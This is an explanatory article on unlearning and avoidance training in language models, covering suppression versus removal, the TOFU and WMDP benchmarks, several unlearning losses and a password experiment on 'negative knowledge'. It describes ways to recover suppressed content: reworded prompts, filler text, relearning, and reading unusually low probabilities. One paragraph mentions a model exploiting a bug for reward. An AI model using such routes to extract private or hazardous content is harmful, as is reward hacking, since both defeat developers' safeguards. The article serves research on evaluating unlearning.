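# Whether language models trained to avoid content in one prompt still use it in another

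## What it means to avoid content without losing it

Avoidance training is any training that makes a language model less likely to produce particular text in response to particular prompts. Developers use it to stop chatbots from giving out private details, reciting copyrighted books or explaining how to culture a dangerous virus. They can penalise the unwanted text, train the model to prefer some other response, or supply a replacement answer such as a refusal. The avoided content is the text or fact that the training targets. Training covers a limited set of prompts, so a model that avoids the content on those prompts may still produce it when someone asks for it differently.

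Much of the relevant research is on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in unlearning to around 2016 and to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Copyright and safety became motivations later. An unlearning method usually uses two sets of examples: a forget set, which it should suppress, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

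### Prompts and probabilities

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability P(y|x) to every possible continuation y. Each continuation is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

Suppose a model was trained on text that gives the locker code of Marta Oskeld, an invented person, as 4719, and that its tokenizer splits the number into the tokens 47 and 19. If the model assigns 47 a probability of 0.9 after a question x about the code, and then 19 a probability of 0.8, P(4719|x) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, called the log-likelihood, because it turns a long product into a sum. Here the log-likelihood is about −0.33, and it falls towards minus infinity as the text becomes less likely.

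Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the prompt through a stack of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The adjustable numbers in these layers are the model's weights. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples. Avoidance training is usually a kind of fine-tuning.

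Let X be the set of prompts used in avoidance training, and let y be the content the model is trained to avoid. The training lowers P(y|x) for prompts x in X, but the objective doesn't specify what happens to P(y|x′) for a prompt x′ outside X. The same weights produce both probabilities, so lowering one will often lower the other, but only an experiment can show by how much. Researchers call a difference between the training prompts and later prompts a distribution shift.

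Someone could ask for Oskeld's code in at least three ways: with a direct question, an unfinished sentence ("Marta walked up to her locker and typed in"), or a multiple-choice question that lists 4719 among four codes. Suppose the avoidance training used only the direct question. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for the correct code before and after the training, for two models that the training affected differently.

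| Prompt | Before training | After: code still in the weights | After: code gone from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Unfinished sentence | 60% | 55% | 0.01% |
| Four-way choice | 95% | 90% | 25% |

A tester who tried only the direct question would see two models that almost never give the code. The other prompts separate them.

### Suppression and removal

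The middle column of results shows suppression, where the model does not produce the content on some prompts but its weights still hold it. The last column shows removal, where the weights no longer hold the content, so no prompt can bring it out unless the model guesses it or works it out afresh. The 25% in the bottom row is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and the 0.01% is the chance among ten thousand codes.

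Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact form. Let Y be the answer to a question, treated as a random variable because it could have been otherwise, let θ be the weights after the original training, and let U be the unlearning procedure. U removes the answer if and only if the mutual information between U(θ) and Y is zero:

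I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In the locker example, if the code had been 8302, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably from the actual ones. Deeb and Roger limit the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, since a model can come close to guessing many other facts from general knowledge.

By this standard, a very low probability can itself be a sign of suppression. A model with no trace of the code should not give 4719 a lower probability than any other number. In the table, the suppressed model gives it a tenth of the probability expected by chance, so a user who can read the model's probabilities could find the code by looking for the number with an unusually low probability.

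In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) say that unlearning should bring a model's output distribution as close as possible to p*, the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set. The definition is sound, but closeness has to be measured on a sample of prompts. If the sample contains only prompts like those in training, a model that suppresses the content can measure as close to p* as one that no longer has it. Ren and colleagues conclude from published attacks that methods designed to remove content have mostly suppressed it instead.

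A low score on one prompt doesn't establish that a model has lost the content. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on four-choice biology questions. The original scored 66.5%. Two versions, one trained with an unlearning method called RMU and the other with one called ELM, both scored about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers put irrelevant filler text before each question, the ELM version's score rose to 57.3%, while the RMU version's stayed at about 30%.

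Deeb and Roger tested whether RMU had removed the knowledge from Zephyr-7B by using a relearning test, which checks whether brief retraining brings content back faster than a model could learn it from scratch. They retrained the RMU version of the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that were not in the retraining data. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy on those other facts. So even if a model resists a set of reworded prompts, the content may still be in its weights.

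How much this matters depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression can be enough for a commercial product, provided the model does not reproduce the content under the conditions its developer expects. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppression would probably not satisfy a law requiring the deletion of training data. The practical difficulty with relying on suppression is that a distribution shift takes the model outside the conditions its developer expects.

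### Content known beforehand and content met only under penalty

In most avoidance training, the model has already learned the content, usually in pretraining, before the first penalty. Oskeld's code, for example, might have been on a web page in the pretraining data. Avoidance training can then meet its objective by stopping certain prompts from eliciting the code, while the code remains in the weights. A new prompt can still recover the code if the training didn't stop that prompt from eliciting it.

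A model can also learn content from penalised examples alone. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, describes a model that happens to find a bug in its developer's code and exploits it for a higher reward. The developer cannot fix the bug, so it trains the model on the episode with the lowest possible reward. The model may then memorise the bug to avoid it. Roger uses the term "negative knowledge" for what a model learns from text it saw only in penalised examples.

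A model can learn to refuse every question about locker codes without storing any of them. But to make 4719 less likely than other four-digit codes, it must somehow encode in its weights which code to avoid, and that encoding might influence its answers to other prompts. In Roger's experiment with random passwords, a small model rated passwords that had appeared in its training only with a penalty slightly above chance.

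Roger thinks that jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a model's training, are probably not evidence of negative knowledge. They tend to draw out harmful text, such as descriptions of illegal activities, that the pretrained model could already generate before it was trained to be harmless. Roger infers this from the kind of content involved and did not trace individual jailbreaks to their sources, but the argument is reasonable. A successful jailbreak usually shows that suppression failed to carry over to a new prompt, and it is not evidence that a penalty taught the model anything.

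The remedies differ too. A developer who fears negative knowledge can keep secrets out of the penalised examples. In *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, a post about the same experiment, Roger recommends roughly this unless developers can show that the effect is very unlikely to arise in their systems. This does not remove a secret that the model learned in pretraining.

### Why every test needs a never-trained reference model

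Experimenters often report a recovery rate, the share of test prompts on which the model produces the avoided content after avoidance training. This rate is hard to interpret alone because a model can produce the right answer without having stored it. A never-trained reference model, which is a comparable model that never saw the avoided content, provides a baseline. Its score on the same prompts shows how often guessing succeeds.

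A model can score well above zero on facts it has never seen. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B about invented authors and scored its answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.364 before fine-tuning on the facts and 0.985 afterwards. Much of the initial overlap presumably came from repeating the author's name and the wording of the question, so a score of about a third after unlearning would not be a sign of a leak.

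Some answers can be guessed from the question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the recovery of forgotten content with a model that correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on Al-Kuwaiti might well give the same answer because of the name, and only testing a reference model would show how often.

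Deeb and Roger ran this kind of control for their relearning test. They invented random names and birth years, trained a model that had never seen them on four fifths of the list, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, where random guessing gives 25%. Training on some of the facts therefore helped it little or not at all with the others, so a much higher score from an unlearned model would have to come from information still in its weights.

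Fresh derivation is harder to rule out than guessing. If the retain set includes the phone number of Oskeld's school and a remark that Oskeld uses its last four digits as a locker code, a model without any record of the code could still work it out. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this problem with a set of facts that includes family relationships, where one fact often follows from others. Preventing the model from deducing a single unlearned fact can require unlearning more than ten facts. A reference model exposes both derivation and guessing, provided its training data include everything except the avoided content itself.

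Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues agree that retraining keeps the data from influencing the weights, but argue that it doesn't control what the model outputs. A model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Retraining is also prohibitively expensive for a large model.

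### Two benchmarks: TOFU and WMDP

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids the need to repeat pretraining by using facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The never-trained reference, which *TOFU* calls the retain model, requires only one more fine-tuning run, on the retain set alone. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* described the benchmark as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

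TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model directly with the reference. For each question about a forgotten author, the experimenters calculate a truth ratio by dividing the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the two models' truth ratios, and forget quality is the test's p-value. A high value means that the test found no clear difference. On the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions, the test could miss a real difference. The score also comes from the same questions that the unlearning method trained on. Maini and colleagues raised the possibility that unlearning changes a model's outputs only "around a particular query".

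*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge that models pick up in pretraining. They cover knowledge adjacent to the most dangerous material, so that publishing them does not spread that material. The paper also introduced RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

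For biology, Li and colleagues trained with RMU on research papers, without using the test questions. The drop in accuracy on those questions therefore shows that avoidance carries over from one kind of text to another, which a standard TOFU score does not test. They also acknowledge that accuracy on the questions cannot establish whether the knowledge is completely gone.

WMDP has no ready-made reference model, because making one would require repeating pretraining without the hazardous material. Experimenters usually compare scores with the 25% expected from random guessing. That baseline is probably too low, since a model with only ordinary knowledge of biology can sometimes rule out a wrong option.

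The two benchmarks can also give different results on how durable unlearning is. Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to knowledge from pretraining, then retrained the models on part of it. On the remaining facts, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. They also tested invented birth years, which they had taught by fine-tuning, as TOFU does. There the figure stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. They tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, but a method that does well on TOFU may still do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

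## How a penalty lowers the probability of text

Training reduces a single number, the loss. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Methods of avoidance training differ mainly in the loss they use. Each loss below depends on the model's behavior on the training examples, and none directly measures whether the weights still hold the avoided content.

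### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training minimises the prediction loss, −log P(y|x). Gradient ascent climbs it, which is the same as minimising

L = log P(y|x)

averaged over the forget set. For Oskeld's locker code, x would be the direct question and y would be 4719.

A language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). If training could change the logits directly, one step of size η that penalizes token y would lower that token's logit by η(1 − p_y) and raise the logit of every other token i by ηpᵢ. When the penalized token 47 has a probability of 0.9, its logit drops by only 0.1η per step. When it has a probability of 0.001, the drop is 0.999η. The drop is therefore largest once the model has already stopped producing the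 text, and the loss keeps lowering the logit because log P(y|x) has no lower limit.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". When they used it to make a model forget two of TOFU's invented authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. With ten or twenty authors, it never reached 0.05, the level they treat as meaningful forgetting. The models' general abilities collapsed too, and their answers turned into gibberish. A collapsed model's recovery rate of zero is not evidence that the content was removed, because any model that can no longer write a sentence would have the same rate.

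The loss also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. Suppose the probability of 47 has fallen almost to zero, while 83 has a probability of 0.6 and 12 has 0.3. The next step raises the logit of 83 by 0.6η and that of 12 by 0.3η, so 83's lead over 12 grows. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalised text is already improbable. *SPS* (2026) argues that the same effect narrows the range of a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own responses. The replacement could be a wrong code, a refusal or a repeated word, depending largely on what the model already ranked highest.

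### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it to train models on human preferences. In unlearning, the penalised response is the content to be avoided, and the preferred response can be a refusal such as "I don't know". *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses one such method for comparison.

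DPO also needs a frozen copy of the model from before the avoidance training. Papers call this copy the reference model, but it is not a never-trained reference model, because it has usually seen the avoided content. "Starting model" is a clearer name. If P₀ is the starting model's probability, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the penalised one, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(P(y⁺|x)/P₀(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x)/P₀(y⁻|x))])

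where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The expression in square brackets is the margin: how far the preferred response has risen since the start of training, minus how far the penalised one has risen. The margin is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the log probability of the penalised text then falls by 20 nats, that text becomes about 485 million times less likely. If the preferred text has not moved, the margin is 20. With a β of 0.1, β times the margin is 2, and the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13.

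The gradient of the loss contains a weight that multiplies the push on both responses:

w = σ(−β × margin)

This weight approaches its maximum of 1 when the model gives the penalised response a much higher probability than the starting model does. It is 0.5 at the start of training and σ(−2), or about 0.12, in the example. Other things being equal, the gradient in the example is therefore about 24% as strong as it was at the start.

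The weight depends only on the probabilities of two responses to a training prompt. A model could reach a margin of 20 by learning to recognise the direct question and then lowering the logit of 47 in its last layers. The loss would fall to 0.13 even if the parameters that connect Oskeld with 4719 were unchanged, and from then on it would do little to change them.

Other prompts get less of a push too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives an approximate formula for how one training step on a prompt x changes the log-probabilities of the first token after another prompt x′:

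Δ log P(·|x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt x. K measures how much a weight change that shifts those logits also shifts the logits on another prompt x′, and A converts the shift in logits into a shift in log-probabilities. When the DPO weight falls to 0.12, G shrinks, and so does the effect on every other prompt. If the model still completes the unfinished sentence about Marta's locker with the code at that point, more training on the direct question will do little to stop it.

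Training can slow down less than the 12% figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues and Roger all used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. If the gradients shrink equally on all examples, AdamW partly compensates. But a penalised example still loses influence relative to anything else in the training mix, such as a retain set.

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so both can become less likely. If the log-probability of the penalised text falls by 30 nats and that of the preferred text by 10, the loss is again 0.13. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), several analyses have found that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" to 4719 may therefore produce text that was in neither response.

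### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is DPO without the preferred response. It needs only the forget set and the starting model:

L = (2/β) log(1 + (P(y|x)/P₀(y|x))^β)

The NPO loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight 2P^β/(P^β + P₀^β), where P is the text's current probability and P₀ is its probability before NPO training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With a very small β, the weight stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

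The table compares the weights for β = 0.1, assuming that the preferred response in DPO does not move.

| Fall in log-likelihood of the penalised text | DPO loss | DPO weight | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 nats | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 20 nats | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 1 |

For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance between the trained and starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their TOFU experiments, NPO combined with a retain set was the only method to achieve meaningful forget quality on twenty authors while largely preserving the model's other abilities. NPO's fading weight prevents collapse, but it also lets training settle while the content may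 still be in the model's parameters.

NPO weights a text by how far its log-likelihood has fallen from the starting model's, regardless of how likely the text still is. Suppose the starting model gave one passage a log-likelihood of −1 and another −40. After each has fallen by 20 nats, NPO gives them the same weight, although the first is still e³⁹ times as likely as the second. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this reference model bias in *Simplicity Prevails*. They found that NPO did worse on short answers than on long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of a TOFU forget set and 0.81 on the longer half.

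Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the starting model and divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the text, |y|. In its usual form the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + P(y|x)^(β/|y|))

Under SimNPO, the push fades as the text's average probability per token falls, so text that is still likely gets a strong push even if its probability has already fallen a long way. Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO on ten TOFU authors. But SimNPO still depends only on the probability of the listed answers after the listed prompts, and it doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

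### Training on replacement answers

The developer can instead supply a replacement answer ỹ, such as a refusal or an invented code. The simplest method is ordinary training on ỹ with the loss −log P(ỹ|x). The avoided content does not appear in this loss, but it becomes less likely as a complete answer because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, found that training Llama-2-7B on replacement answers did not reduce how much of the original text it held. For two TOFU authors, a score from 0 to 1 designed to measure how much of a text is stored in the weights was 0.80 before unlearning, 0.84 after training on replacement answers and 0.06 after gradient ascent. One likely reason is that the new answer competes with the old one mainly at the first few tokens. Once a prompt contains the beginning of the old answer,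 the loss does not directly affect how the model continues.

Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) adds a penalty on the original answer. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) give the starting model a question and its true answer and ask it to write plausible answers with the facts changed. For Oskeld, these might give her code as 8302 or 5561. The researchers then train the model using the DPO loss, with the invented answers as preferred responses and the true one as the penalised response. Using several invented answers per question keeps the model from becoming confident in a single false one.

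The researchers had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers about forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. With twenty forgotten authors, the score was 0.86 for AltPO, 0.65 for DPO with refusals and 0.20 for NPO. Mekala and colleagues attribute NPO's low score to the fact that it doesn't train the model on what to answer instead. They also argue that learning a stock refusal requires larger changes to the weights because it is so unlike the model's usual answers. AltPO's replacement answers fix this problem, but its loss is still a DPO loss, which sets a margin between answers to the training questions, with the same fading weight.

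### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Its forget and retain sets can be ordinary text, without questions or answers. Li and colleagues choose a layer and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. If h(t) is the layer's activation at token t, h₀(t) the activation in the starting model, and c and α are constants, the loss is

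L = ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The first term is an average over tokens in the forget set, and the second over tokens in the retain set. Training drives the activations on hazardous text towards a single large, meaningless vector and keeps those on other text where they were. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the enlarged activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the change lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

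RMU does not constrain the model's outputs, and it leaves most of the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update the chosen layer and the two before it, so any part of the avoided content stored in other layers is still there.

The method is sensitive to its settings. Dang and colleagues found it less effective at middle and later layers and proposed a variant to fix this, while Wang and colleagues got their best results at a middle layer. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned each method separately and tested the models on paraphrased questions. Their score subtracts the percentage loss on retained facts from the percentage loss on forgotten ones. On twenty TOFU authors, RMU scored 85.9, SimNPO 62.8, DPO 44.5 and NPO 43.0. On facts about real public figures, which a different model had learned in pretraining, SimNPO scored 22.1,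 NPO 8.5 and DPO 0. The lower scores on real figures are consistent with Deeb and Roger's results, although the change of model may account for part of the difference.

### How a very low probability can reveal the text

Roger's passwords consist of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so a model with no information about a password gives each possible token a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. If DPO lowers a password's log-probability by 20 nats, spread evenly over its tokens, each token falls by 1.25 nats, to 1.1%, and the other 25 options at that position rise to about 4.0% each. As with Oskeld's code, a user who can read the probabilities can recover the whole password by finding the least likely token at each position and adding it to the prompt before moving to the next. The model would almost never generate the password, but its probabilities give the user log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, per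 token and 75 bits in total.

The procedure fails if the penalty mainly lowers the probability of the first tokens. The DPO loss depends on the probability of the whole password, so lowering the log-probability of the first token alone by 20 nats gives the same loss of 0.13. The user would see that the first token has a probability of less than one in ten billion and identify it immediately. But the remaining 15 tokens would still have a probability of 1/26 each, leaving about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible passwords.

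In Roger's training set, the penalty probably can't fall on the first token, because the 2,560 penalised passwords and the random passwords that the model should prefer all start with one of the same 26 tokens. Three tokens can form 17,576 combinations, enough to single out most of the penalised passwords. A model could therefore meet the objective by recognising a password from its first few tokens and making the next token very unlikely, without storing the rest.

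If the model already knew the text, a penalty that makes only the first words less likely may leave it able to produce the rest. For example, the model can avoid the sentence "Marta's locker code is 4719" by making "Marta's" an unlikely first word. A prompt that already contains "Marta's locker code is" may then produce the code, because the loss did not require the later tokens to become less likely.

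Low probabilities are also harder to use outside such a simple setting. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely after any given prompt, so the user needs a short list of candidates that would otherwise be about equally likely, such as four-digit codes. But if the model has learned to refuse all questions about codes, every candidate will be unlikely. Many users can't see the probabilities at all. RMU may leave less evidence, since its loss does not single out the correct answer and so does not directly train the model to rank it below the wrong ones.

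A loss can also set a floor on a token's probability. Yüce and colleagues use the loss p^β log p for a token of probability p. It is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), so reducing the probability further would raise the loss. With β at about 0.31, the minimum is at 1/26, which is chance level for Roger's passwords. In principle, this loss would not leave an unusually low probability that could be detected. It would also not lower the probability of a token already at chance, so penalising a password the model doesn't know would teach it nothing about that password. However, ordinary text has no single chance level, so a floor that suits one token will be wrong for another.

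Even without access to probabilities, a user may be able to tell which topics a developer targeted. Mekala and colleagues used a gibberish detector to score answers about the forgotten authors, then tested whether the scores distinguished an unlearned model from a reference model never trained on those authors. With twenty authors, the difference was clear for NPO (p ≈ 10⁻¹³), but there was no significant difference for AltPO (p = 0.92). NPO's nonsensical answers show that the model was trained on the subject, though they don't reveal the forgotten facts.

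### Keeping other behaviour unchanged

Most unlearning methods add a second term to the loss:

L = L_forget + λL_retain

The constant λ sets how much the retain set counts. L_retain is often the ordinary prediction loss on retain-set answers. It can also be the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the starting model's and is zero when the two are identical. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of retain term alongside NPO and recommend the KL divergence.

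In Fan and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent on ten TOFU authors reduced the model's score for general usefulness from 0.62 to 0.00 without a retain term and to 0.56 with one. The term can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues increased its weight in NPO from 0 to 2, forget quality rose, but it fell when they increased the weight to 5. They suggest that the retain set preserves the form of the answers while NPO changes the facts in them.

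The choice of retain set partly determines what the model loses. Li and colleagues collected biology and computing texts for the retain set but found that RMU worked better with general encyclopaedia text, because training on texts close to the forget set could restore the suppressed knowledge. The resulting model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security, which they had not meant to suppress.

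Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, has a comparable term. It maximises the reward r(x, y) that the model's responses earn, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The term keeps the model from drifting into odd text that happens to earn a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from this objective and uses its exact solution:

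P*(y|x) = P₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, reducing a response's reward by 2 lowers it by 20 nats relative to the other responses. No finite penalty brings its probability to zero.

If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential cancels out and P* equals P₀ on that prompt. Suppose the training prompts include the unfinished sentence about Marta's locker, but the developer penalises the code only after the direct question. The best model under this objective would complete the sentence with 4719 exactly as often as before. Erasing the code from the weights would change that completion and so lower the model's score.

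A retain set that has nothing to do with Oskeld would not penalise erasure in this way, so a model that had lost the code could get the same loss as one that withheld it after the direct question. But retain sets often contain prompts that resemble the forget set, such as questions about other people's lockers, and the model must answer those as before. It can satisfy both terms by changing its behaviour only when it detects a cue that separates the penalised prompts from the rest.

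## The password experiment: learning from text that was only ever penalised

Roger built a cue of this kind into a small experiment, which seems to be the first direct test of negative knowledge. Certain passwords appeared in training only in penalised examples, always after the word "regular". Roger then measured how likely the model was to produce them after the word "reverse". They became slightly more likely than chance, but only for part of the training and only under particular conditions.

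### Three kinds of password

The passwords are random 16-token strings, so they can't have appeared in pretraining and a model can't infer them from other facts. The experiment can therefore use chance level, 1/26 per token, as its baseline and doesn't need a reference model that was never trained on the passwords.

| Kind of password | Number in the main runs | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
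|---|---|---|---|
| Useful-negative | 2,432 | Penalised | Trained as correct |
| Held-out-negative | 128 | Penalised | None |
| Random | 8,192 in the first phase | Trained as correct | None |

Each of the 2,560 negative passwords appears 60 times in the training data, while no random password appears more than once. The result depends on the 128 held-out-negative passwords, which the model is never trained to produce after any prompt. Training on the useful-negative passwords teaches the model to answer "reverse" with passwords it should avoid after "regular".

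The useful-negative passwords represent a situation that could arise in practice, where penalised examples contain correct pieces of code that appear nowhere else in the training data. If the developer then trains the model to write correct code, training would reward the model for using those pieces. Roger worries that the model would start to use other penalised content too, including content nobody meant it to use.

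### Three phases of training

The main model was Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. In the first phase, Roger trained it to predict random passwords after "regular". Since no password repeated, memorising them didn't help, and the model ended up giving each of the 26 tokens a probability of about 1/26.

The second phase used only DPO, the preference method described above. In each pair, the preferred response was a random password and the penalised one was a negative password, both after "regular". The two kinds of password look alike, so the model can tell them apart only by storing something about the negative ones. Roger froze half of the network's layers during this phase, so training could not change their weights.

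In the third phase, Roger trained the model to predict the 2,432 useful-negative passwords after "reverse". DPO and the training on random passwords continued, with DPO weighted five times as heavily as each of the other two objectives. The model could learn the useful-negative passwords from scratch, which would leave the held-out ones at chance. It could instead reuse what it had stored about the useful-negative passwords in the second phase, which could also make the held-out passwords more likely because the model had stored them under the same penalty.

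In the third phase, training rewarded the model for using 95% of the penalised passwords, and the test was whether this spread to the other 5%. The model therefore did not start using penalised passwords because of a change of prompt alone, which limits what the experiment shows about penalties in general.

### A small effect at the best moment

Roger's score is the average log-probability of a held-out password's tokens after "reverse", taken at the point in the third phase where it was highest:

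M = max over t of (1/NL) Σₙ Σₗ log Pₜ(token l of password n | "reverse", earlier tokens)

Here t is the moment in training, N = 128 is the number of passwords measured, and L = 16 is their length. Chance level is log(1/26), or about −3.26.

Over eight runs, each with different passwords, the probability per token averaged 13% above chance (p < 0.0003), a score of about −3.14. Choosing the best moment inflates this score, because even noise has a highest point. Roger therefore calculated the same score for random passwords. It came out slightly below the chance level of log(1/26), so the choice of moment is unlikely to explain the result.

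A 13% increase raises the probability of a token from 0.038 to 0.043. Over 16 tokens, this compounds to 1.13¹⁶, making a whole password about seven times as likely. Its probability rises from 26⁻¹⁶, or 2.3 × 10⁻²³, to 1.6 × 10⁻²². Someone who drew a million passwords a second from the model would still need about 200 million years, on average, to get a particular one. The increase reveals 2.8 of the password's 75 bits.

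The average also doesn't show where the gain comes from. The score would be the same if the probability of one token in each password rose sevenfold, to 27%, while the other 15 stayed at chance, or if the model fully recovered about five of the 128 passwords and stayed at chance on the rest. For someone with a secret in the training data, five complete passwords would be far worse than a slightly higher probability for all of them.

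In Roger's training curves, the score on the held-out passwords rises above chance during the third phase and then falls back. This may be because the model becomes more confident as it learns the exact useful-negative passwords, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Giving the correct token a probability of 0.1% lowers the score by 3.65 nats, which cancels a 13% gain in probability on each of 30 other tokens. If so, a score back below chance would not mean that the model had lost what it knew about the held-out passwords.

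A single point in training is enough to show that penalised text can become more likely after another prompt. But measuring at the point where this effect is strongest overstates the risk in a finished model, because a developer would have to stop training near that point by accident.

### The conditions it needed

The effect disappeared when Roger removed the prefixes. This is unsurprising, because the third phase would then train the model to produce the useful-negative passwords after the same prompt on which DPO penalises them.

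The effect also disappeared when the second half of the network was not frozen. The last layers of a transformer turn its activations into logits. If the model memorises the passwords there, it can store them just as tokens to make less likely, and no later layer can use the information for anything else. Freezing the second half forces the model to memorise the passwords in earlier layers, so later layers can still use them.

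The paper is inconsistent about which half of the network was frozen. It gives the second half in the description of the method and a figure caption, but the first half in one sentence of the results. The second half is much more likely, since the reason for freezing makes sense only for the later layers. Either way, developers don't normally freeze half of a network during avoidance training. Roger expects the freezing to matter less in much larger networks, but the experiment gives no evidence for that.

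The effect appeared only when the share of held-out passwords was below 25%. At 25%, 1,920 useful-negative passwords would still have taught the model what "reverse" means, so it is unclear why the effect should vanish. It also appeared in only some of the Pythia models that Roger tried. We therefore can't infer from this result whether the far larger models now in use would show the effect, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

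### Other kinds of penalty

Roger chose DPO because a model memorises passwords much faster with it than it would with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since both methods implicitly optimise the same objective, he expected a long enough run of reinforcement learning to give the same result.

That expectation is doubtful for random passwords. Reinforcement learning usually penalises only responses that the model writes itself, and the model would write a particular password with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³, so training would almost never penalise it. The expectation fits Roger's example of the exploited bug better, because the model wrote the penalised code itself.

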